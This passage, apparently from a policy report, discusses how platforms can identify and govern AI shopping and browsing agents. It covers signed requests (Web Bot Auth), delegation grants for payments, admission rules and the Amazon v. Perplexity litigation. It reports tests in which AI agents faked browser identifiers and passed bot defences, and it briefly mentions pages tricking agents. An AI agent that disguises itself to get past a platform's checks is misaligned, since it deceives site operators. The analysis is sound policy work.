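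The marketplace would learn more by asking who is responsible for the account. It could ask the customer to confirm that an agent is acting for them, choose what the agent may do, and accept that complaints and penalties will fall on them. The customer might allow messages to sellers and purchases up to $200, but not changes to the delivery address. If the agent sends the same message to 500 sellers, the marketplace can withdraw the agent's permission and still let the customer use the site by hand.

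X already tells users in its rules that they are ultimately responsible for third-party applications they authorise to use their accounts, but its liveness check requires only evidence of a human.

The person responsible for an agent doesn't always have to give their name. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use personhood credentials to vouch for their agents while staying anonymous. On a forum, a pseudonym would be enough to limit each person to a few agents and to stop someone from returning after a ban. A marketplace would need more, such as a verified payment account, to recover stolen money.

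For risky actions, the platform can ask the person again. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, argues that a check should link a person's deliberate approval to a specific action. Before the assistant pays for the bicycle, the customer's phone could show the seller, the price and the delivery address, and ask for a fingerprint to approve exactly that purchase. If the price then changed from $180 to $280, the approval would no longer be valid. A fingerprint given at login would not protect the customer in this way, because it would not be tied to a specific purchase.

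This check can fail too. A fraudster can pay someone to accept responsibility, and a customer who gets 20 requests a day may approve them all without reading. Unlike a human-only check, it also requires the marketplace to tell the assistant a customer has authorised from any other software presented as acting for that customer.

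## Letting legitimate agents identify themselves

A marketplace that holds customers responsible for their AI assistants needs a way to recognise those assistants. With agent identification, an agent uses cryptography to prove which operator runs it and, in some designs, which user it acts for and what that user has allowed.

Several large companies already sign their agents' requests, so a site can check who the operator is. Methods for proving that the user gave permission are less developed and come mainly from research proposals and payment companies. The harder problem is that many sites give an honest operator little reason to identify its agent.

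### Why a user-agent string proves nothing

A program can put any text in its user-agent string, so a scraper can copy the one that Google's crawler sends. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, an AI agent called Crawl4AI replaced its browser's real version number with an older one. A filter that blocked listed user-agent strings stopped only one of the 12 tools tested, a scraping program called Scrapy, and let in all six AI agents.

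An agent may have an innocent reason to send Chrome's user-agent string. Sites use the string to decide how to display a page, so an agent built on Chrome may have to send it for the page to work. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that the agent's operator may still want the site to recognise the agent. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was partly about Perplexity's refusal to use an identifying string, but anyone else could have copied such a string.

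IP addresses are harder to fake, but many operators rent theirs from cloud companies, and an address can have a bad reputation because of how an earlier customer used it. A password would also identify an agent, but its operator would have to arrange one with every site the agent might visit.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, the protocol that Meunier and Major describe, uses digital signatures and needs no prior arrangement between the operator and the site.

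As with a passkey, there is a private key and a public key. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard address on its own domain. Before the agent sends a request, it assembles a text, *m*, from the parts of the request it wants to protect. It then computes a signature:

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

The site rebuilds *m* from the request it received and runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*). The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that text.

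Suppose an agent orders a $120 heater at 10:00. A well-protected request would contain the following parts.

| Part of the request | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Site | shop.example | Makes the signature useless at any other shop |
| Action and page | Submit an order at the checkout | Makes it useless for any other action or page |
| Digest | A short code computed from "one heater, $120" | Reveals any change to the order |
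| Signature-Agent | assistant.example | Tells the shop where to find the operator's public keys |
| Key identifier | A code computed from the public key | Tells the shop which key to use |
| Created and expires | 10:00 and 10:05 | Limits how long the signature works |
| Nonce | A random number used only once | Lets the shop recognise a repeated request |
| Signature | The value *s* | Protects everything above |

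The shop fetches the directory from assistant.example, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks the key that matches the identifier. It then verifies the signature, checks the time and looks up whether it has received the nonce before.

If an attacker intercepts the order and changes the quantity to ten, the digest no longer matches. If the attacker resends the original order at 10:03, the signature is still valid, but the shop has already recorded the nonce and can refuse the repeat. By 10:06, the signature has expired.

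Much of this protection is optional. The protocol requires the signature to cover the site's name and the directory's address, but not the page, the action or the order. Anyone who saw such a minimal signature could reuse it for any page or order on the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, and they let each site decide whether to require nonces. A minimal signature is probably good enough for a crawler reading public pages, but not for a purchase. A shop can refuse a weakly signed order and ask for a new signature that includes the parts it needs.

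Sometimes the shop can't finish the check, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to record these cases as "unverified", separately from failed signatures. The shop can then treat the visitor like any other who hadn't signed.

### Who signs and who verifies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a Web Bot Auth working group that planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026 (IETF, *Web Bot Auth*). The signature protocol became a working group draft only in September and isn't yet a finished standard. The group hasn't ruled out other designs, and it scheduled 40 minutes for signatures and 40 for an anonymous alternative at its July meeting (IETF, 2026).

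Some companies already sign requests from their platforms, though the standard isn't finished. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Cloudflare itself among them. Fayolle and colleagues tested six AI agents and reported signature headers from only one, ChatGPT Agent, in early 2026.

A small shop doesn't have to write its own verification code. Cloudflare, which 22.7% of websites used in May 2026, checks signatures for its customers, and so does Akamai. Cloudflare also has a separate category for "signed agents". Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines them as agents that are generally directed by end users, run on a platform that signs their requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy.

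### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the protected parts of the request. If the shop knows that the address belongs to OpenAI, it can conclude that the request came from OpenAI's systems or from someone who stole its key. A signature from an unfamiliar domain shows much less, because anyone can register a domain and publish a key there.

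Even so, if a domain the site doesn't recognise signs 10,000 requests over six months without causing trouble, the site can base its decision on that record. Other bots can't claim it by copying a string. But an operator with a bad record can start again under a new domain, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this.

The signature doesn't identify the user. The IETF group's charter excludes authenticating end users, tracking bots' reputations, and defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions. In its directory entry for Browser Run, a service that runs browsers for customers, Cloudflare lists itself as the operator but notes that end users can control the bot. A shop that verifies the signature can therefore tell that an order came from Cloudflare's computers, but not which customer was using them.

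The signature also doesn't show that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too. This rarely matters to a shop, which cares about the payment, but it would matter to a service that gave AI agents free access and wanted to keep out simple scrapers.

A site can therefore use Web Bot Auth to partly determine whom the software acts for. The signature is strong evidence that software sent the request, since people don't normally sign their requests, but it isn't evidence that the order is honest.

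### Adding the user and the permission

The simplest addition is a description of the agent. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) sets out a file in which an operator states its identity, the agent's purpose and its expected request rate. A site could compare that rate with the agent's actual traffic. But the operator writes the card itself, so a dishonest operator can describe a scraper as a research tool.

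*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID instead of identifying only the company behind it. A party dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information such as safety certifications or past incidents. If one customer's agent sends scam messages, a marketplace could report or block that instance without acting against millions of others. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an AI system can have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts people.

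An instance ID doesn't prove that a user gave permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind many "log in with" buttons. The extended system uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and sets out what the agent may do. A site can check the delegation token's signature and later use the token as a record of who authorised what.

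*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes sending a delegation token with each web request. An agent could then use its user's newspaper subscription without revealing the user's identity. Web Bot Auth leaves delegation for later work. If an agent uses another company's remote browser, the agent and the browser can both sign the same request, but the two signatures show only that the browser forwarded the agent's request, not that the agent authorised the browser or that a user authorised either of them.

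Payment companies want proof that a customer authorised an agent, because they have to settle the dispute when a customer denies ordering something. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens to use in place of a card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, builds on Web Bot Auth. It lets a shop see whether an approved agent is there to browse or to pay, and can help the shop recognise a returning customer.

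Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with Mastercard, American Express and others, records permission in signed "mandates". If the customer is present, they approve the exact contents and price of the cart. If the agent will buy something later, the customer signs a mandate that sets limits such as a maximum price.

### One purchase from permission to payment

This example combines features of these proposals and doesn't follow any one protocol. On Monday, a customer asks an agent to buy an electric heater. In their bank's app, the customer allows the agent to spend up to $130 on one heater, including home delivery, until 6 p.m. on Friday, and confirms with a fingerprint.

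The bank issues a signed grant with a reference number, the delivery address, the expiry time and the agent's public key. The bank keeps the spending limit private, because a shop that saw it in the grant could raise the price of a $120 heater to $130.

On Tuesday morning the agent finds the heater for $120 plus $8 for delivery. It signs the order and attaches the grant. The shop makes five checks before accepting the order.

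| What the shop checks | Why this order passes | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator's agent send this order? | The signature matches the operator's published key | Someone changed the quantity on the way |
| Did a bank issue the grant? | The bank's signature is valid | A fraudster wrote the grant |
| Does the grant name this agent? | The key in the grant matches the key behind the order | A thief copied the grant to another agent |
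| Does the order fit the grant? | The address matches, and the bank approves $128 | A total of $135, or another address |
| Is the grant still in force? | It is Tuesday, and the bank reports no cancellation | The customer has cancelled, or it is Saturday |

The bank has to keep the running total because the shop can't see what the agent spends elsewhere. If two shops received the grant at the same moment and each checked only the $130 limit, the agent could spend nearly $260. When the bank approves the first order, it reserves $128, which leaves only $2 for an order at a second shop.

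The customer can cancel the grant before it expires. If they cancel at noon, a shop that checks each order with the bank will refuse one at 12:01, but a shop that downloads a list of cancelled grants once an hour might accept one at 12:30. The bank can still decline the payment, so it should block payments under a cancelled grant as well as adding the grant to the list.

The third check is weaker if an operator uses one key for all its customers. A thief with an account at the same assistant could attach the stolen grant to an order, and the operator would sign it with the right key. To prevent this, the operator could give each customer's agent its own key or refuse to attach one customer's grant to another's order. An instance ID like the one Chan and colleagues propose would help.

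These checks limit the damage an agent can do but don't guarantee a good purchase. A dishonest site might trick the agent into buying a useless heater for $128. A thief who has taken over the customer's phone and bank account could also create a valid grant. The shop therefore still needs its ordinary fraud checks.

### When declaring pays

An operator takes a risk when it identifies its agent, because a site can use the signature to block the agent. Akamai lets its customers challenge, delay or block bots even after it has verified their signatures. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) reports that sites often block users' agents along with abusive ones because they can't tell them apart. According to Cloudflare, some large operators accept being traceable in exchange for reliable access, while others avoid identifying themselves because they expect to be blocked, want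 anonymity or act for end users.

An operator might worry that signing its agent's requests will get the agent stopped. Of the six AI agents Fayolle and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT Agent was reported to sign its requests, and it got stuck at Cloudflare's Turnstile, a check meant to keep bots out. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw passed every defence with at least one of the models tested. The researchers suspect that something in ChatGPT Agent's headers caused the delay, but they didn't test whether it was the signature.

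Suppose an honest operator is deciding whether its agent should declare itself to a site, and a completed purchase is worth 10 units to the user. If the agent hides and the site catches it, the site locks the user's account, and the user loses 5 units. If the agent declares itself, the user loses 1 unit in privacy and effort whether or not the site admits it. A refusal causes no further loss because the user can go elsewhere.

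| How the site treats declared agents | Average payoff from declaring | From hiding, if the site catches 20% | From hiding, if the site catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks all of them | −1 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Admits half | 4 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Admits 95% | 8.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

If the site catches 20% of hidden agents, an agent is better off declaring itself only when the site admits more than 80% of declared agents. If the site catches half, that threshold falls to 35%. Better detection therefore gives agents more reason to declare themselves, but a stricter detector may also flag more people as agents.

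If the site blocks every declared agent, honest operators gain nothing by declaring theirs. They do better by hiding than by staying away unless the site catches at least two-thirds of hidden agents. A site that blocks declared agents will therefore see few honest declarations and may wrongly conclude that honest agents don't exist.

To make it worthwhile for agents to identify themselves, a platform has to promise not to block, secretly restrict or mislead them merely for doing so. If it does refuse an agent, it should say so openly so that the user can try another shop. It should use the identification only for access and security. When one user's agent misbehaves, the platform should act against that user if it can, because blocking the company that operates the agent would also punish its other users whose agents identified themselves.

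The platform shouldn't promise to skip its other checks for signed orders. An operator such as OpenAI signs orders for all its users, including any fraudsters, so trusting every signed order would invite fraud.

Operators can test whether a platform keeps its promise. A company whose agents visit a shop thousands of times can compare how often signed and unsigned visits succeed. If signed visits succeed less often, the company can stop signing at that shop. A user with one failed order can't make this comparison, so published admission rates would help smaller operators.

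### Who controls the registries

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that signatures would help sites block anyone they like, including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, they could demand licence fees that researchers, archivists and start-ups can't afford. EFF also warns that sites could shut out accessibility tools.

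Another objection concerns the company that keeps the list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the use of signatures but criticises Cloudflare's version for letting Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access. Cloudflare accepts bot registrations, checks signatures for its customers, and is testing a gateway through which sites can charge for pages and other resources. It would earn more if agents had to use its services, so it has a conflict of interest in deciding which ones to approve.

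Supporters can reply that the protocol itself needs no central registry. Any operator with a domain can publish a key, and any site can verify it. The working group's early *DRAFT Charter* warned against "choke points" around the identity of bots, and the approved charter tells the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". Sites can also block bots without using signatures, though less accurately.

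This reply is correct about the protocol but doesn't answer the objection. If a company that protects more than a fifth of websites leaves an agent off its list, the right to publish a key does little to help the agent. Sites could reduce the company's power by accepting any valid signature for ordinary browsing, with a modest limit on requests, and using approved lists only to grant higher limits. A list keeper could also publish its criteria and let operators challenge its decisions.

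People who run small or open-source agents, such as OpenClaw on a laptop, may not own a domain on which to publish a key. A draft submitted to the IETF discusses third-party directories that host other people's keys, which would remove the need for a domain. But many sites would still not recognise the key, and if only one person used it, every signature would identify that person.

### Tracking and stolen keys

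Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because sites could use it to track that person across the web. A key shared by millions of users doesn't allow this, so customers of a large operator get more privacy from Web Bot Auth than people who run their own agents do. Delegation tokens can also identify users unless their designers prevent it.

Anonymous credentials could help prevent both tracking and selective blocking. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system in which an organisation called an anchor checks that bots meet its conditions, which might include being operated by a registered company. A bot can then prove to a site that the anchor has approved it without revealing which bot it is. The site can limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't use the credential to single out a competitor's bot or link a bot's visits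 to each other.

This privacy prevents a site from keeping a list of approved or banned bots or auditing what a particular bot did. If the anchor registers bots cheaply and with few checks, one operator can collect many credentials and exceed the limits. Anonymous credentials therefore suit a news site that wants to prevent overload much better than a shop that may need to find out who placed a fraudulent order.

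Mozilla's proposal, PACT, works in a similar way for people as well as bots, much like a personhood credential. A user might get a token from a company that already knows them, such as a VPN provider, and exchange it for a credential that works at other sites. If an agent carries its user's credential and behaves badly, a site can reduce the credential's allowance without learning who the user is. The user then loses access too, which gives them a reason to supervise the agent. Mozilla describes PACT as an early design that still needs thorough security and privacy analysis.

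Stolen keys are a more immediate danger because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key at once. The operator can remove a stolen key from its directory, but a site will keep accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, sites may keep a copy for 24 hours, which would give a thief up to a day to impersonate the operator.

Operators can shorten this period by letting sites keep copies of the directory for only a few minutes, though sites would then have to fetch it more often. They can also use a separate key for each agent, so that one theft doesn't expose them all. For purchases, the bank's grant is a second defence, because a thief with only the operator's key can't spend a customer's money.

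### What a missing signature shows

Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. The visitor could be a person, an honest agent whose operator hasn't adopted the protocol, or an agent that is trying to hide. Wang and colleagues also note that even harmless operators may not identify their agents consistently.

We have no good public figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. In early 2026, only one of the six AI agents in Fayolle and colleagues' test was reported to sign its requests, but this counts products rather than visits. Cloudflare's list of companies that sign gives only examples, and it predates Meta's Muse. Muse accounts for more than half of measured agent requests, so Meta's decision about signing could change the overall share more than the decisions of hundreds of small operators.

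Sites have also been slow to adopt standards for agents. Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains and found that 78% had a robots.txt file but only 4% used it to state their preferences about AI, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026). Fewer than 15 sites had either of two newer files that describe a site's services to agents. These figures don't measure adoption of Web Bot Auth, but they suggest that operators can't expect most sites to be ready for their agents.

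In the illustrative social network, where 16.5% of flagged accounts are harmful agents, a missing signature adds little evidence that an account is one of them. If one in six harmless agents signs, no harmful agent does, and the network sets aside the signed accounts, harmful agents make up 18% of the remaining flags. Even if every harmless agent signed, the figure would be only 33%, because the remaining flags would still include 9,800 people, who don't sign.

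With the losses assumed earlier, 33% is high enough to justify asking for verification but far below the 91% needed for suspension. The figure would be lower if some harmful agents signed. If harmful agents signed as often as harmless ones, a missing signature would not be evidence that an agent was harmful.

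## Deciding which agents to admit

Even when a signature proves which operator runs an agent, the platform has to decide whether to let that agent in. It also needs a rule for unsigned visitors, many of whom are people.

### Four admission rules

A platform can admit agents unless they do harm, admit those that declare themselves, admit only those it has approved or contracted with, or admit none.

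A site with no rules about agents admits them by default, though its ordinary rules against fraud and spam still apply to them. This may be the most common position, since few large sites use robots.txt to state their preferences about AI. Some may restrict agents in their terms of service instead.

Amazon's policy for its sellers' software relies on AI agents to declare themselves. They must "clearly identify themselves as automated systems", follow Amazon's Agent Policy and stop if Amazon asks. Amazon can therefore turn away an agent even if it has declared itself and done nothing wrong.

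Amazon's terms for shoppers have a similar rule. According to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" must identify itself as an agent in its user-agent string. It must not imitate human behaviour or bypass CAPTCHAs, and must answer truthfully when Amazon asks whether it is human. Because the user-agent string is easy to fake, the rule depends on operators being honest.

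The English Wikipedia admits only approved bots and uses trial runs to vet them. Trials suit software that makes the same kind of edit thousands of times, but a shop couldn't hold one for every customer's errand. It would probably approve the companies that make agents instead, which would favour companies big enough to negotiate.

A ban on all agents makes most sense where the platform needs people's own effort, as in a paid survey. Asking participants to promise not to use AI can deter honest people but does little to stop those willing to lie.

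### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using AI agents on its store. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released its Comet browser, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's agent, the Assistant.

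Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply while the case continued. She found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, even if customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that her ruling extended the precedent from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* to AI agents. Under that precedent, a platform can revoke a third party's access even if the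 user consents.

The order barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. But the order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it in mid-March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

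At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested one possible analogy, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Another judge said the law, enacted in 1986, was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers.

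### Why the court held that the user accesses Amazon

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. To decide who that was, the court followed the path of the data.

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find a heater on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser then sends the resulting requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

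The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and "whoever" to mean a person or company. The Assistant couldn't violate the statute because it "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then had to decide whether the customer or Perplexity had accessed Amazon. It held that the customer had, with the Assistant's help, because the customer's browser made the connection.

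Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were directing the browser, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in an address. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) sets out both arguments and explains that the court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a site.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the court worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose people to prosecution just for using an AI-assisted browser.

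Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the court considered this argument weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The court also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

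The reasoning fits a law against breaking into computers, but the distinction it makes has little to do with what a shop experiences. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, the same customer could buy the same heater with the same instructions, but Perplexity might then count as the one accessing Amazon.

### What the ruling leaves open

That line matters for Muse, the source of most measured agent traffic. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so the ruling may not protect Meta.

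The ruling also gives operators a legal reason to run agents on users' own machines, where the agents are harder to recognise. If operators do this, platforms could lose some of their evidence about who is acting.

The court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. It also left open claims in contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs. In a footnote, it noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

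A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim has failed. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public LinkedIn profiles did not count as access "without authorization" under the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

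Terms of service usually bind the customer, who may never have thought about whether an assistant was allowed. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the Ninth Circuit's ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. In comments on the post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users, and warns that people could unintentionally run into serious legal trouble if websites put up more contractual barriers. Goldman also sees why the law might support a shop that has clearly refused agents, since server operators need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

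On August 14, Amazon reinstated binding individual arbitration and a ban on class actions in its consumer terms, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). Customers whom Amazon mistook for agents would probably have to bring their complaints individually.

### Amazon's next steps

Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

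Amazon then turned to technical blocking and contract law. On September 20, it began blocking Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Muse's users saw a pop-up stating that access by "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that server evidence contradicted. If Amazon proves that Comet communicates differently from how the court believed it did, that could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

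Amazon didn't need a court order to block Muse, only a way to recognise it.

### The platform's reasons for refusing agents

Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and to travel agencies, which deal with airlines. In its view, an agent that has a customer's permission still needs the shop's.

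Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because secure storage lets the agent use them without seeing them. Both companies could be right. Keeping passwords from the model reduces the chance that a malicious page will trick it into revealing them, but Meta still stores them, and anyone who broke into that storage might steal many at once.

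Customer service is another reason to refuse agents. Amazon complained of a "degraded shopping and customer service experience" when it told Perplexity to stop. If an agent orders the wrong heater, the customer will probably call the shop, and its staff will have to work out whether the agent, the customer or the product page caused the mistake. Constantin reports that Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalisation on its pages, so that people see products that aren't based on their shopping history.

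Amazon also has a financial reason to want people on its pages. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent that goes straight to the requested product may never show its user a sponsored one. That would be a loss to Amazon, but it isn't evidence that agents put customers at risk.

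### The case for users' own tools

After the ruling, a Perplexity spokesperson argued that people should be free to "choose whatever AI they want", according to Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Customers may already ask a friend to order something or use a browser that fills in their address. An agent can do more of the work, which could especially help people who find crowded shopping pages hard to use.

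Agent makers also point out that Amazon has a competing product. In May 2026, Amazon put its AI assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar and made it the default for users (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

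Civil liberties groups were more concerned about the law Amazon had chosen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the ACLU urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of that law. One can share their concern and still think a shop may refuse agents in its terms.

The August ruling did not decide whether excluding rival agents breaks competition law. The court considered consumer choice only when deciding whether an injunction was justified. A platform's motives are also hard to prove, because a rule against undeclared agents can protect both customers and the platform's own assistant.

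In November 2025, Amazon added a rule blocking "ChatGPT-User", the agent that fetches live information for ChatGPT, according to Modern Retail (2025). Such a rule works only on software that gives its real name, so a demand for transparency can't be the reason for it. Amazon may have had other reasons, such as preventing scraping. But other operators now have reason to think that declaring an agent may get it blocked.

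A platform could answer the charge of favouritism by publishing its security requirements and admitting any agent that meets them, including a rival's. It could also hold its own assistant to the same requirements. A small shop that refuses agents restricts users' choice less, since its customers can easily go elsewhere. A marketplace where many sellers find most of their buyers has a much stronger obligation to justify a refusal.

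### Rules about identity and rules about conduct

Each admission rule requires the platform to know something different, and so puts people at a different risk when it is wrong.

| Rule | What the platform has to establish | What can happen to a person mistaken for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Admit unless harmful | What the visitor did | Nothing, unless their conduct also broke a rule |
| Admit declared agents | Whether an undeclared visitor is an agent | The platform accuses them of hiding an agent |
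| Admit approved agents | Whether the visitor is an agent, and whose | The platform refuses them as unapproved |
| Admit none | Whether the visitor is an agent | The platform refuses them |

If the illustrative social network from earlier banned all agents, it would treat 9,800 people as rule-breakers because its detector mistakes them for agents. The 14,250 harmless agents it flags would have broken the ban but done no other harm. A rule requiring agents to declare themselves would make suspects of the same people, and they couldn't comply by declaring an agent because the declaration would be false.

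A rule about identity can also leave honest users unsure whether it applies to them. After Amazon announced its policy for sellers' agents, one seller asked whether GETIDA, a service that recovers money Amazon owes to sellers, counted as an "Agent". PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* found no official answer in the forum thread. It is similarly unclear whether "semi-autonomous" in the shoppers' terms covers a browser that fills in a whole checkout form.

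Suppose the network instead limits every account to 100 messages a day to strangers. It can enforce this limit by counting messages, without first deciding whether software is sending them. A person who uses dictation and sends ten messages is within the limit even if the typing looks automated, while someone who sends 500 by hand has broken it.

A message limit can still stop harmless senders and miss harmful ones. A charity might message 150 new volunteers on the morning of a flood, and a fraudster might need only three messages. The network therefore has to define the harm more carefully than it would under a ban, and allow exceptions. This is harder, but the charity can at least see the limit and ask for a higher one.

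Conduct rules are also less effective when each account looks harmless on its own. An operator who wants to send 5,000 messages a day can spread them across 50 accounts and stay within the limit on each. To stop this, the network has to find out whether one operator runs all 50. That requires information about the operator's identity, but not about whether the operator is using AI.

Some harm also happens too fast or is too serious for a platform to act only after an agent has behaved badly. A bank, for example, would require both agents and people to have permission before they could empty an account.

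### When speed is the harm

Ticket sales are hard to govern with conduct rules, because a buyer can obey every limit and still shut others out by being faster. Suppose 1,000 tickets go on sale, with a limit of two per buyer, and 10,000 people want them. If 500 people use agents that finish in five seconds, the agents could take every ticket before anyone else has typed in a card number. The other 9,500 people would have almost no chance, even though no agent exceeded the limit or deceived the seller.

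The seller could prohibit purchases that take less than 30 seconds, but agents would wait 30 seconds and still finish ahead of someone who needs a minute. The rule might also block a fan whose browser fills in the form. If the seller keeps tightening the rule until it catches the agents, the rule becomes an agent detector and makes the same kinds of errors.

A better answer is to hold a draw, so that speed gives no advantage. If buyers can enter at any time during one day, all 10,000 have the same 5% chance of winning the right to buy two tickets. The people with agents would win about 25 of the 500 purchases, and the seller wouldn't need to know who had used one.

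The draw favors people who enter many times. If a reseller adds 2,000 entries under different accounts, it wins about 83 purchases, or 167 tickets, and everyone else's chance falls to 4.2%. The seller therefore needs a way to limit entries per person, such as a personhood credential or a ticket tied to a name. With that limit, a reseller who could recruit only 20 people to enter would win about one purchase on average.

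So this test only partly supports the claim that conduct rules require less knowledge of who is acting. The seller no longer needs to know whether software filled in the form, but it does need to know whether two entries come from the same person. That is more useful for a ticket seller to know, because a reseller can also pay people to enter by hand.

*Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case, also shows why the supplier of the software may matter. Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers grab scarce tickets. The facts are unclear, but Goldman understands that the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the brokers might be the ones who accessed Ticketmaster, but by relaying their requests RMG took a more direct part in the purchases than Perplexity did in Comet's.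 A platform that acts only against individual buyers could miss a supplier that helps thousands of them evade its limits.

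## Giving notice, reasons and a way to appeal

Any platform with a rule about AI agents will sometimes apply it to the wrong person. A marketplace might, for example, restrict a seller whose dictated messages look like an agent's. The seller can explain that no agent wrote them, but only if the marketplace tells the seller about the restriction and someone there reads the reply. European law requires most platforms to give notice and reasons, while American law mostly leaves the choice to the platform.

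### What due process means on a private platform

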